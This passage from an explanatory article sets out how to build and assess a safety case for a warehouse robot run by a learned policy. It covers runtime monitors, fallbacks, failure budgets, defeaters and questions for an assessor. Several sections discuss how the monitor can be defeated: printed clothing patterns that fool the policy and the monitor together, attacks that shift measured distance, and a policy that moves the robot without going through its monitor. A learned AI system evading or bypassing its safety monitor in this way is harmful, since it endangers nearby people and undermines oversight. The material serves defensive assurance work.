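| Trakas and colleagues | Each step, up to a chosen probability | Whether the starting margin is safe, and how fast the risk can grow |
| Pan and colleagues | Model errors, up to a chosen probability | Whether the real motion is smooth enough |
| Huriot and colleagues | The share of steps with a misjudged score, over a long run | When the errors occur, and whether the fallback is safe |
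| Farid and colleagues | The average over environments from one distribution | Any other distribution |

Only the stopping rule could support a worst-case claim by itself. The learned methods can still reduce the rate of unsafe actions in ordinary use, with a simple rule as the final check.

### When the monitor or fallback can't help

If the policy and monitor use the same camera, the vest can fool both. Separate sensors help only if they work on different principles, since two cameras of the same type would record the same pattern. The programs that process the readings must also be separate. Littlewood and Rushby cite a 2008 Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, in which a poor method of removing spikes from sensor data had no independent backup.

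No monitor can react to something that its sensors can't detect. Wan and colleagues put a number on this. Let α be the probability that the monitor permits full speed when somebody is hidden behind a shelf, and β the probability that it refuses full speed when nobody is there. Then

α + β + δ ≥ 1

where δ measures how well the readings distinguish the two situations, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly. If the readings are identical, a monitor that permits full speed at most 1% of the time when somebody is there must refuse it at least 99% of the time when nobody is. Besides slowing the robot near shelves, the owner can fence off the gap so that nobody can stand there.

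A fallback can also cause an accident. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-driving taxi that dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street because its software misjudged the situation and began to pull over when it should have stayed where it was. Pulling over is a sensible response to many faults but was dangerous here, so the developer has to check a fallback in each situation that might trigger it, including the moments after a collision.

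Some machines have no safe stop. A drone that switches off its motors falls, and a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may be hit from behind. Their fallback has to keep controlling the machine until it reaches a safe place, so it needs its own sensors and power, and its own proof that it works. The monitor must also act while a safe place is still within reach. For a drone, this depends on battery charge as well as position. A field two kilometres away is a landing site only while the drone has enough charge to reach it, so the set of permitted actions shrinks as the battery drains.

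### The robot's safety case

A safety case brings the claims and evidence together so that others can check them. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires one without prescribing a design. AMLAS, guidance from the University of York, covers the learned component, from its safety requirements and data through training and verification to deployment. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) offer templates for the whole system, including its requirements, hazard analysis, monitor, learned sensor and later changes.

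In the templates, a *claim* is a statement about the system, *evidence* is a fact that supports it, and an *argument* explains why the evidence is enough. Bloomfield and colleagues also ask developers to write down *defeaters*, which are reasons a claim might not hold. One kind contradicts the claim, such as a video of the robot hitting somebody. The other kind weakens the support for it, such as the discovery that all the brake tests took place on a dry floor. The developer answers each defeater with more evidence or changes the claim.

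The robot's case could have five branches:

| Claim | Kind | Main evidence | What voids it |
|---|---|---|---|
| In ordinary use, there are fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour | Distributional | Operating hours, staged demands on the monitor and hardware failure rates | New weights, a new site or changed staff habits |
| No pattern printed on clothing prevents the robot from stopping in time | Worst-case | Proof of the stopping rule, inspection of the monitor's inputs and brake tests | Clothing that hides people from the scanner, or a change to the brakes, loads, floor or speed limit |
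| The robot stops in time even if an attacker adds up to 0.5 metres to the measured distance | Worst-case | The same proof with 0.5 metres subtracted, and an analysis of attacks on the scanner | A published attack that adds more than 0.5 metres |
| Nobody without the signing key can change the policy or monitor | Worst-case | Signed files and provenance records | A stolen key or a new supplier |
| People hardly ever appear too close for the robot to stop | Distributional | Speed limits at shelf ends, barriers and site logs | A new layout |

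The last branch is easy to overlook, but every other branch about stopping depends on it. If somebody steps out closer than the stopping distance, the monitor and fallback can both work perfectly and the robot will still hit them. The failure budget therefore needs a line for such cases:

| Source | Dangerous failures per hour, at most |
|---|---|
| Brakes, scanner and computer | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Unsafe actions that the monitor fails to prevent | 10⁻⁴ × 3 × 10⁻³ = 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
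| People who appear too close | 10⁻⁷ |
| Total | 10⁻⁶ |

Showing the middle line takes 37,000 hours and about 1,230 staged demands, with 97.5% confidence in each of the two tested bounds. Showing the third line from operating records alone would take 30 million hours, so the developer should instead use barriers and low speeds to make such encounters physically impossible wherever the layout allows.

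The branches also show which evidence the developer has to collect again after a change. If the developer retrains the policy, the proof of the stopping rule still holds, but the first branch needs another 37,000 operating hours, which a fleet of 100 robots can collect in about 15 days. A new warehouse affects more of the case, because people may behave differently there and the floor may be more slippery. The developer then has to repeat the brake tests as well as the operating hours.

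Once the robots are in service, the monitor's log can give early warning that the claimed failure rate is wrong. If the policy proposes an unsafe action less than 10⁻⁴ times an hour, a fleet of 100 robots running day and night should average no more than about seven such actions a month. If the owner counts 20 in a month, the claimed rate is almost certainly wrong, even if nobody has been hurt. UL 4600 calls measures of this kind safety performance indicators.

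A new attack requires a faster response. If someone publishes a way to hide from the scanner, the second branch becomes invalid that day, however good the operating record is. The case should name a person who watches for such reports and can slow or stop the fleet.

### Questions for an assessor

1. Which claims are about a rate, and which cover every input in a stated set?
2. Has anyone changed the weights, sensors, site or speed limit since the developer collected the evidence?
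3. What do the policy and monitor share? Check the sensors, power supply, clock, software libraries and written requirements.
4. Can the policy move the robot, or change the monitor's limits, without going through the monitor?
5. Did the staged demands resemble the policy's real mistakes, including those in dust and poor light?
6. From which states does the fallback work, and did anyone test it at the edge of that range?
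7. What harm could an unnecessary stop cause?
8. Which numbers would change if somebody chose the inputs deliberately?
9. If the developer calls a part "perfect" or "verified", what exactly is the property, and how likely is the proof to be wrong?
10. Who can withdraw the safety claim, and what would make them do it?

Some safety cases use one kind of evidence where the claim needs the other, usually by accident. These are common signs:

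| What appears in the case | What is wrong | What the developer should provide |
|---|---|---|
| Millions of safe hours, as evidence that the robot resists attacks | Nobody was trying to make it fail | A threat model, and a proof or a documented search |
| A policy's failure rate multiplied by a monitor's PFD, for a deliberate attack | The attacker controls both numbers | A worst-case claim about the monitor |
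| A proof for one walking person, as evidence of a failure rate for the whole site | Some encounters fall outside the proof | The probability of those encounters |
| "Safe at all times", from a theorem that holds with 95% probability | The theorem allows failures | The probability, and whether it applies to a step, an encounter or a lifetime |
| An average error rate, for a monitor that must work in every encounter | The errors may all come when somebody is close | A bound for each encounter, or a fixed rule behind the monitor |
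| A SIL certificate for the computer, as evidence about the policy | The certificate doesn't cover the policy's decisions | Separate evidence for the policy or for the monitor that overrides it |
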